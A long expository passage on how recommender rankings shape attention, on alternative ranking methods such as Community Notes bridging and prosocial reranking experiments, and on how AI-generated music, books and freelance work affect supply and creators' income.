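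This audit suggests a loop in which engagement raises a post's rank and a high rank brings more engagement. It cannot prove that a high rank brings engagement, since a good post might attract comments at any rank. The statistical model was also incomplete. In it, posts with higher vote totals were more likely to drop off the list, probably because of something the researchers had not measured.

Members of the same team therefore ran an experiment. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular with ten posts each and asked them to select between one and three that they wanted to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 lowered the odds that someone would select it by about 40 percent. (The odds are the chance that someone selects the post divided by the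 chance that they do not.)

Moving a post from the lower half to the top multiplied its odds by about 1.7. Being interested in a post's topic multiplied the odds by 1.4, and regularly reading the community it came from multiplied them by 2.1. Yet only 4.6 percent of participants said position had influenced their choices. They did not rate posts placed higher as more relevant, more trustworthy or better made, so position seems to have affected what they noticed rather than what they thought of it.

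The top post received 13 percent of selections and the tenth post 9 percent. On a live page, those selections would influence the next ranking, so this small advantage could grow. The experiment used still images of only ten posts, and it does not show how quickly attention falls further down a long feed.

Showing the numbers of upvotes and comments made no measurable difference, which seems to conflict with Music Lab. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026) found that such numbers had a strong effect. Americans in the study chose one news article from each of four lists of ten, arranged in random order. For 204 of them, the articles also showed randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares. Articles at the top received 17.8 percent of clicks, compared with 7.8 percent at the bottom. Articles with the most likes received 21 percent, compared with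 7.2 percent for those with the fewest.

The most likely explanation is that every post on r/popular is already popular, so the counts don't help people much in choosing between them. In the news experiment, the numbers ranged from a handful to thousands, and the researchers deliberately exaggerated the differences. Most real feeds probably fall between these cases, mixing popular posts with ones that hardly anyone has seen.

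### Music, short video and memes

Most recommenders personalize their lists, so there is no single top position to compete for. David Holtz and colleagues (2020) studied the effect in a field experiment on Spotify. Some users saw podcasts chosen to match their music listening, and others saw podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalization increased podcast listening by 29 percent. It made each person's podcast listening about 12 percent less diverse but increased diversity across all users by 6 percent. A recommender can therefore narrow what each person hears while spreading attention over more works.

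Podcasts may differ from songs, and the evidence on songs is less direct. Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that Spotify users whose music listening became more varied had generally shifted from recommendations towards choosing music themselves. But people who become curious about new music may search more, so this does not show that recommendations had kept their listening narrow.

Short-video apps give users less choice, because the next video plays without their requesting it. Karan Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) analysed 9.2 million video recommendations from 347 TikTok users who donated their data. They estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the first thousand videos a user saw were recommended based on interests the user had already shown, for example by liking similar videos. The rest could include much unfamiliar material, although TikTok may also use signals the researchers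 could not see.

Memes are jokes, images and phrases that people copy and alter online. In 2012 Lilian Weng and colleagues simulated a social network in which each user could pay attention to only a few memes at a time. All the memes were equally appealing, yet a few spread very widely and most soon vanished, much as memes did on Twitter. Limited attention and the links between users were enough to produce viral hits without a recommender, so a meme's success is weak evidence that people liked it better than the alternatives or that an algorithm favoured it.

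Money can also affect recommendations, as it once affected airplay. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, artists and labels choose songs for the service to recommend more often in settings such as automatic play after an album ends. In return, Spotify keeps 30 percent of the recording royalties from those plays. Critics have compared this to payola. When Spotify announced the scheme in 2020, it said it would quickly pull back songs that listeners did not respond to. This helps guard against promoting songs people dislike, but it does less for equally good songs without a deal, since Music Lab suggests that an early lead can last.

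Staff can also intervene directly. In 2023 *Forbes* reported that TikTok employees could "heat" selected videos to give them more views, and sometimes did so to attract influencers and brands. According to an internal document, these videos accounted for 1 to 2 percent of daily views.

### How creators adapt

Creators respond to a ranking much as record companies responded to Top 40 radio, by making more of what seems to succeed. In a 2022 study by Gurjar and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, users who suddenly became popular began posting more often, and their new posts resembled the one that had made them popular. A ranking can reduce variety even among works it has not yet ranked, because creators make what they expect to rank well.

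Sometimes creators know roughly what a platform rewards. In 2012 YouTube began to give more weight to watch time than to clicks, and many creators responded with longer videos. On TikTok, where viewers can swipe past a video, creators often put a question or a surprising image in the first few seconds.

Spotify counts a play only after 30 seconds, which gives songwriters a reason to hold listeners' attention from the start. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin (2018) found that the average instrumental introduction in American top-ten hits fell from more than 20 seconds in the mid-1980s to about 5 seconds in 2015. But the decline began long before streaming, when listeners could already change the radio station or skip a track on a CD, though streaming may have continued it.

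Creators also try to avoid penalties. Many TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they believe the app suppresses videos containing "kill". Unlike Hitchcock, who knew what the censors objected to, they often have to guess. Chan and colleagues describe YouTube creators who change how they make videos to try to suit the algorithm without knowing how it works.

### What is new about recommenders

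A studio executive who rejected a script could often prevent the film from existing. On YouTube or TikTok, nearly anybody can publish, and most of the selection happens afterwards. This gives a chance to people whom no studio would have hired, but creators have to pay to make works that the recommender may show to almost nobody. One company's rule can also now affect audiences in most countries at once, which Breen's and Reith's rules could not.

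Personalization helps people with unusual tastes. A Top 40 station could play only one song at a time, so it had to choose songs that most listeners would accept, whereas a recommender can offer Georgian choral singing to the few who want it. But personalization also makes the selection harder to see. A British listener in 1935 knew that the BBC would not play dance music on a Sunday and could look for it elsewhere. If a recommender never shows someone a song, he may not know that there is anything to look for. He can't find out by asking a friend either, because they get different recommendations anyway.

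Recommenders also react much faster than human gatekeepers. The BBC did not start systematic audience research until 1936, fourteen years after its first broadcasts. On Reddit's r/popular, a post kept the same rank for seven and a half minutes on average and stayed in the top 100 for about six hours. At that speed, a work can gain or lose an early lead before anyone has time to review it.

Some gatekeepers have made their rules clearer than others. The Production Code was a public document, and producers could bargain with Breen over a line or a scene. Socialist realism was much vaguer, and writers often had to learn its limits by seeing whom the Party punished. Creators on most platforms likewise have to infer the rules from what succeeds and what disappears. Even on X, which has published its weights, a creator cannot know what response the model will predict from each viewer.

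Audiences may not realize that there is a rule. Chan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Eslami and others, in which more than half of 40 Facebook users did not know that an algorithm selected the posts in their feeds. Awareness has probably grown since, but in a later survey, 44 percent of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to change their recommendations.

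## Ranking for goals other than engagement

Besides clicks, replies and shares, the score used to rank a feed can include anything else that software can predict, such as the chance that a user will later say a post was worth her time. Each of these quantities is still a proxy for something harder to measure, so people who want attention can learn to exploit it, as they do with engagement.

### Asking people what they value

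The most direct way to learn what users value is to ask them. Few people would answer questions about every post, so a platform surveys a small sample, trains a model to predict the answers and adds the prediction to each post's ranking score. YouTube described such a system in 2021, in which some viewers rate a video from one to five stars and a model estimates how other viewers would have rated it.

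In the earlier example, Ana's feed ranked a stranger's insult (0.29) above a friend's photograph of a bicycle (0.17). Suppose the model also predicts a 60 percent chance that she would say the photograph was worth seeing, and a 10 percent chance that she would say so of the insult. If this prediction is added to the score with a weight of 1, the photograph rises to 0.77 and the insult to 0.39.

Survey answers are harder to fake than clicks because the platform chooses whom to ask. But people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them, and creators can ask their fans for five stars. People may also give high marks to posts that flatter them, mislead them or, as Milli and colleagues worried, repeat their own views.

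### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes to correct or explain posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that decides which notes to publish. It predicts the rating that user u would give note n:

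r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a global average, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The software infers the raters' positions from who tends to agree with whom, without anyone labeling them as left or right.

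The software chooses values that keep the predictions close to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on iₙ (0.15) as on fₙ (0.03), so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible and only the rest to the note itself. X publishes a note if iₙ reaches 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and two notes appear under a post claiming that a mayor spent 40 million dollars on a statue. The first note calls the mayor's critics liars, and ten raters, all at +1 on the viewpoint scale, mark it helpful. The second links to the budget, which lists the cost as 4 million, and six raters mark it helpful, three at +1 and three at −1.

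| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings | 10 | 6 |
| Viewpoints of the raters | All +1 | Three +1, three −1 |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.42 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, iₙ | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

Every rating is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. For the first note, a shared viewpoint would explain this gap as well as helpfulness would. Because the penalties are unequal, the best fit attributes five sixths of the gap to viewpoint and one sixth, about 0.08, to helpfulness (iₙ). Ten more approvals from the same side would not change iₙ.

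Viewpoint cannot explain the second note's ratings, because moving fₙ towards one side would lower the prediction for raters on the other. With fₙ at zero, the note's helpfulness follows from a formula that Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, set out. One subtracts the other terms from each rating, adds up what is left and divides by the number of ratings plus the penalty:

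iₙ = (6 × 0.5) / (6 + 0.15) = 0.49

Few notes pass this test. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.85 million notes on X up to January 2025. Nearly 60 percent of all ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9 percent of notes had been published. Published notes do seem to work. In Twitter's own tests, people were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet a post if they saw a note under it. But raters often agree only after a false post has spread. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings reflected the quality of notes. In their tests, this achieved the same accuracy with 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings.

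Coordinated raters can also manipulate the formula. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, showed that a group could make its accounts look like those of people with opposing views and then approve the same note. They estimated that fewer than ten such ratings could lift up to 10.7 percent of the lower-scoring notes over the threshold. That analysis covered only the core formula, and X has since added defences against the attack.

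A single scale represents people's disagreements only crudely. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds a second scale and fits the model to data from June 2026. The note term still accounted for the difference between published and rejected notes, so a single scale may be good enough for this task.

Bridging can also rank ordinary posts. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 gave their beliefs on the topics, saw feeds of three posts and answered again. The researchers compared five rankings: random order, total engagement, approval by the reader's own political side, approval by both sides, and expected improvement in the group's accuracy.

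Ranking posts by approval from both sides increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics. Ranking for accuracy helped readers judge facts more accurately than random or engagement-based ranking did. Ranking by approval from the reader's own side produced the least accurate and most polarized beliefs, yet readers rated those posts as more "insightful". Ranking by surveys that ask people whether a post taught them something could therefore have favored the feed that misled them most. Each feed had only three posts, and the experiment did not test whether the new beliefs lasted.

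### Classifiers that read the posts

A language model can score a post for a quality such as curiosity or hostility. The platform then uses the score to raise or lower the post in the ranking. Unlike voting, this works for posts nobody has seen yet.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on X without the company's cooperation. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including support for undemocratic practices and hostility to the other party, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day experiment. Then they moved flagged posts down for some participants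 and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that moving flagged posts down warmed people's feelings towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding more flagged posts cooled them by 2.5. These opposite results support each other, although each is imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw fewer flagged posts reported less anger and sadness when asked inside the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

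Classifiers can measure the wrong thing. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used it, people could have ranked higher by padding their comments. The team also dropped a profanity classifier because it too often penalized constructive comments. Even when a classifier is accurate, somebody has to decide which attitudes to demote, and users may disagree with that decision.

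### Diversity rules and loud minorities

Most diversity rules apply to a whole list. A service might allow one item per source, or require that at least 15 percent of a feed be news. Harald Steck of Netflix proposed a subtler rule in 2018. If a viewer has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, about 30 percent of her recommendations should be action films, even if the model predicts that she would click on romances more often. Publishers can get around a per-source limit by opening more accounts. A list can also satisfy a diversity rule and still be dull, since ten songs from ten countries may sound much the same.

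Another approach, "diversified extremity", tries to make a feed more representative of the people who use the platform. A team led by William Brady designed it and tested it on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, 2026) reports the test, in which 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans used this feed, an engagement-based feed or a chronological one for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

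Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and up to nearly 80 percent more after it. The new feed contained less toxic and outraged material than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. But according to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms*, the broader category of moralized, emotional and group-related content fell by only 6 to 7 percent, and the new feed did not significantly change how hostile their networks seemed to users.

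It is unclear why the new feed worked. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says his team made no decision about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. According to Northwestern's account, the algorithm also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, the experiment cannot show that reducing extreme users' influence was enough on its own.

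### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues compared five rankings at once. They invited researchers to propose new ones, chose three with the help of a panel of judges, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the feeds of American users on Facebook, Reddit and X. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept each platform's own ranking.

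| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on the polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, outrage and similar material | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
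| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

The index combined how warmly people felt towards each party's supporters with how comfortable they would be having them as friends. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers estimate that this would reverse about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States.

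Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

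Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Those who left did not differ measurably from those who stayed, and the drop-out rate was similar under every ranking, which makes serious bias less likely. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. By the final survey in January, participants had used the altered feeds for three to four months.

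All five rankings appeared to lower polarization, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers compared them all with the same control group. If that group happened to become unusually polarized, every ranking would seem to help. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes, which makes at least one chance result more likely.

The result agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' finding, though the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party alone. The Challenge's 1.5 degrees also includes people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5. A difference in how much of the intervention participants received could explain the smaller rise. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only in the browser, and removed 91 percent of the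 exposure to flagged posts.

### Feeds that users choose or instruct

A platform can also let people decide what to rank for. On Bluesky, users can subscribe to feeds that other people have built. According to an article reposted by Brewminate, two research tools, Alexandria and Bonsai, re-rank a feed by the user's own principles, and Bluesky and X are moving in this direction. With a language model, a user could write "more woodworking, no election news until Friday", and the model would score each post by how well it fits the request.

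People can game such a feed by writing posts to match common requests, much as websites once filled their pages with popular search terms. Whoever runs a feed could also take money to include certain posts. And some people would ask for a feed that confirms everything they believe.

Most people may never ask for a different ranking. Most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the algorithmic feed, although they could have switched to the chronological one. The default ranking will therefore probably matter more than the alternatives.

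### Whether platforms would adopt them

X uses bridging for notes, and Meta, TikTok and Google now use similar systems. Notes are easy for platforms to accept because volunteers write them and the platform doesn't have to reorder the feed, which could reduce advertising revenue. Meta is a partial exception. According to a leaked document that Stray and colleagues cite, it used approval from diverse groups as a signal for ranking comments.

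The evidence on whether these rankings reduce engagement is encouraging but incomplete. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though their experiment could have missed small changes. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones attracted no more than moderate political posts. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by demoting hostile political posts, as long as it keeps the other political posts. In the Challenge, the extra time people spent on X suggests that the company's own ranking did not maximize use. Users would have spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, and a few seconds per user could matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

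Brady thinks companies may change anyway, because chasing short-term engagement is starting to bring diminishing returns. The Copenhagen researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary.

The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the ranking would then reach phones, that less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and that journalists and politicians would change what they write. But they might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards, which no experiment with a browser extension can test. Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system for custom feeds on Bluesky and related apps, which could test this on a small scale.

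### Art and music

Nearly all of these experiments concern politics, and their results may not carry over to art. When political opponents both find a note helpful, that is some reason to trust it, but a song that fans of heavy metal and fans of choral music both like may just be inoffensive. A music service that ranked songs by such agreement could end up resembling Top 40 radio, and the songs that a few people love would drop furthest in the ranking.

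Diversity rules are more promising for music. Lorenzo Porcaro, Emilia Gómez and Carlos Castillo (2023) gave 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music for twelve weeks. Most had not known or liked the genre much beforehand. The researchers varied how diverse the tracks were and found that diversity made people more open to listening to the genre. That is a change in taste, not just in clicks, but the study covered a single genre and too few people to settle how a whole service should rank its music.

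## How cheap AI works affect supply and creators' income

On its busiest days, the French streaming service Deezer now receives more AI music than any other kind. It counts only tracks made entirely by a generative model. The counts and percentages below come from Deezer's announcements, as reported by Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* and The Next Web (2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

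| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

So far, AI tracks have therefore added to the total supply of music, while the supply of other music has hardly changed. But "other music" includes songs that people made partly with AI, so the number of songs made without any AI may have fallen.

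People listen to very little of this music. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), AI tracks get 1 to 3 percent of streams, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 percent across the whole catalogue. If AI tracks got 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those were fraudulent, genuine listening would be less than half a percent of all streams. The share is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. A Deezer researcher told Michigan Public (2025) that much of the uploaded music was essentially spam, though the company's researchers had wondered whether it came from a new musical scene.

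AI music has reached many people's collections. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57 percent already had at least one AI track in their libraries. In the survey itself, which the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The people with AI tracks may still listen to very little AI music. If one saved track in 200 were AI-generated, and these tracks were spread randomly across libraries, a library of 170 songs would have a 57 percent chance of containing at least one.

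Deezer sells its detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to present AI music as plentiful and easy to detect. Deezer says the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At June's volumes, that would mean about 180 missed tracks and at most nine false alarms a day. A new generator could raise these error rates. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters in *Deezer to launch AI music filter* that songs made with some AI assistance are harder to detect.

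### Web pages, books and video

Estimates for the web differ more. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study using the same archive, found signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English pages in July. English pages contain AI text more often than others, so Pew's focus on English cannot explain its lower figure.

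Part of the explanation is probably how the researchers treated detector errors. A detector misses some AI text and flags some human text, and one can correct for both:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Bestvater and colleagues reported the flagged share without this correction. Their detector flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from before ChatGPT, presumably almost all by mistake. At that error rate, a flagged share of 10 percent would mean a true share of about 11 percent if the detector caught 80 percent of pages with AI text, and about 23 percent if it caught only 40 percent. Visokay and colleagues estimated error rates separately for different languages and kinds of site, so their figure is the better guide, although the two teams also sampled pages differently.

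People may read less AI text than the overall figure suggests. In Visokay and colleagues' data, AI text was least common (11.6 percent) on the sites that other important sites link to most, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and most common (27.5 percent) on the least connected sites, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers. However, links are only a rough guide to traffic.

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon have also risen, from between 80,000 and 100,000 in 2020 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to the NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, find that more than half of the titles released in 2025 contained AI text, but that people used these titles less than other books.

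Figures for video are rougher. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026. The lower figure is mostly the sum of company disclosures, and one product, Grok Imagine, accounts for over half of it. Many of these videos are discarded drafts or unpublished clips.

Tests of what platforms show to newcomers come mainly from Kapwing, a company that makes AI-powered video tools. It opened a new account on each platform and classified the first 500 videos by hand. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* gives the share of "AI slop", careless AI content made to collect views, as 59 percent. On YouTube, the count was 104 out of 500 videos, according to RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users*. A single account is weak evidence because a recommender reacts to whatever the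 viewer watches first, and the label depends on a judgement of quality. But some AI video certainly finds an audience. A network of just over two dozen channels about the war in Ukraine drew nearly two billion views, according to DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026).

### How a royalty pool spreads the loss

Most streaming services do not pay a fixed price per play. They put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it in proportion to streams, an arrangement called pro rata:

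payment = pool × (artist's streams / all paid streams)

Suppose the pool is $1,000,000 and listeners play songs 250 million times in a month. Lena's songs get 500,000 of those plays, so she earns $2,000. Then somebody uploads thousands of AI songs and uses bots to play them 10 million times. Total plays rise to 260 million, and Lena's payment falls to $1,923, although her fans listened as much as before. The fraudster collects about $38,500. If the service detects the bots and removes their plays, Lena's payment returns to $2,000.

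Genuine listening to AI songs dilutes Lena's pay in the same way. If subscribers themselves played the AI songs 10 million times on top of their usual listening, she would again earn $1,923. If they played the AI songs instead of other songs, and Lena lost the same proportion of plays as everyone else, her plays would fall to 480,000 and her pay to $1,920. Deezer nevertheless argues that it should pay for genuine streams of AI music because listeners value them.

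AI tracks take little income from other musicians on Deezer. If these tracks got 3 percent of streams and Deezer paid for all of them, other musicians would lose 3 percent of the royalty pool. Deezer removes fraudulent streams, which reduces the loss to under half a percent. Other services may catch less of the fraud.

Most streaming fraud in 2025 apparently did not use AI songs. AI tracks had about 0.5 percent of Deezer's streams that November, so even if 85 percent of those streams were fake, they made up only about a twentieth of the fraud across the catalogue. AI's share of streams has grown since, and AI now lets fraudsters spread fake plays over so many songs that no single one looks suspicious. A man from North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million by using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI songs. A streaming service other than Deezer removed more than 75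 million spam tracks in twelve months, according to the law firm Venable (2026).

### Self-published novels

Novels provide the best evidence of AI works competing for real buyers. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 novels self-published between January 2023 and March 2026 through an AI detector and matched them to Amazon sales. None of the novels disclosed whether it contained AI text.

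| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with over 25 percent AI text sold worse on average, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026. These shares count sales in each book's first 90 days and any advance orders. Some of the books did very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies, before Amazon's cut.

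The middle group probably includes some wholly human books. The detector's makers report a false-alarm rate of 0.04 percent. If that applied independently to each passage, a human novel of 300 passages would have an 11 percent chance of at least one false alarm. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* also warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. The 25 percent threshold is much less sensitive to isolated errors, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' market results held when they changed it.

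Average revenue from books without AI text in their first 90 days fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI had spread latest and least, and where revenue per book rose 35 percent. Across all books, the number with sales in a given quarter grew 19-fold over the period, while revenue grew only ninefold. Those totals overstate the decline in revenue per book because the sample starts with books from 2023, so older titles accumulate in it, and books tend to sell best when they are new.

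This fits the idea that AI books take income from human authors, but does not prove it. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before falling, and the writers who published without AI in 2025 may differ from those of 2023. One exceptional genre out of eight is also weak evidence. Human-written books held about 63 percent of the top 25 places in genres with more AI books, compared with 88 percent where AI was rare. Some of that gap would exist even if AI books harmed nobody's sales, because any new group of books will take a few places. Revenue per book fell more steeply in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that pays authors from a shared fund, much as Deezer pays musicians.

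Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who were already publishing before language models arrived have since released more books, while their output of books written without AI has stayed stable. They also find that readers gained modestly from the wider choice. However, stable output does not rule out falling revenue per book, because authors can keep writing while earning less.

### Freelance work

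AI's effect is easier to isolate in freelance markets, because ChatGPT and image generators arrived suddenly and affected some jobs much more than others. Researchers compare the change in work that is more exposed to AI, such as copywriting, with the change in less exposed work over the same months. The difference is the estimated effect of AI, provided that both kinds of work would otherwise have followed the same trend.

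In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu applied this method to job posts on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and programming had fallen 21 percent relative to jobs that rely on manual skills. After image generators appeared, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17 percent. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for the most replaceable skills, including writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below its expected trend, with the sharpest drop in short jobs.

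An earlier form of AI had also affected translators. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American regions where people took up Google Translate at different rates. In regions where its use rose by one percentage point more, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed individual freelancers on the platform Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, writers and others in exposed occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. For designers and illustrators, image generators cut jobs by 3.7 percent and earnings by 9.4 percent. A strong record of past work did not protect freelancers from these losses.

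Job posts fell much more than earnings, partly because a post may never lead to a hire and a freelancer who loses one kind of work can look for another. The freelance data end in 2023, when the models were far worse than today's, so the present effects could be larger. In stock photography, AI images have displaced some human ones while increasing the quality and variety on sale. For voice acting, surveys and forecasts are still far more common than causal studies.

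### Forecasts, lawsuits and licences

The music industry's most common forecast is that AI will put nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. It comes from the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, a confederation of societies that collect creators' royalties. CISAC commissioned the study and Deezer took part in it, and both have an interest in protection for existing music. To cause such a loss through royalty pools alone, AI music would need about a quarter of all paid streams, but genuine streams of it make up less than half a percent of the total on Deezer. The loss could also come from elsewhere, for example if advertisers generate their background music, but the forecast was made when the market barely existed.

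Estimates of lost income also matter in court. American copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and one test is whether the copying harms the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta for training its models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in 2025 but suggested that "market dilution", meaning competition from large numbers of AI works, could decide such cases if authors brought evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their study as such evidence. Their sales data came from a major publisher, whose industry stands to gain from the argument.

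The largest payment to authors so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 for downloading pirated copies of books. A judge had already found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The settlement came to about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 books, before legal fees, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. Licences have paid similar amounts. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book to let an AI company train on it for three years.

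In late 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with both Udio and its rival Suno. The companies announced licensed services that would pay participating artists, but did not say how much each would earn. Payments on this scale only supplement the income of most writers and musicians. They also go to people with existing work, so someone just starting out gets nothing.

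### If beginners cannot earn

Many illustrators learn their trade on small commissions, such as a café menu or a cover for a friend's novel. Critics of cheap AI work worry that if it replaced these commissions, fewer beginners could afford to practise, so fewer would become skilled. They argue that AI companies would then have less new human work to train on, which might make their models worse.

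Teutloff and colleagues found that demand fell most sharply for short freelance jobs, which are often the ones beginners can get. But entry has also become easier. Of 385 bylines that kept publishing novels with substantial AI text, 287 released more books a month than before. Someone who could not have finished a novel alone may now earn some money from one, though this may not teach them to write.

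It is much harder to tell whether fewer people are becoming skilled. Uploads of non-AI music to Deezer and the non-AI output of established authors have both held steady, so there is no sign of a collapse so far. But neither figure isolates beginners, and it may take ten years to notice a drop in the number of new illustrators.

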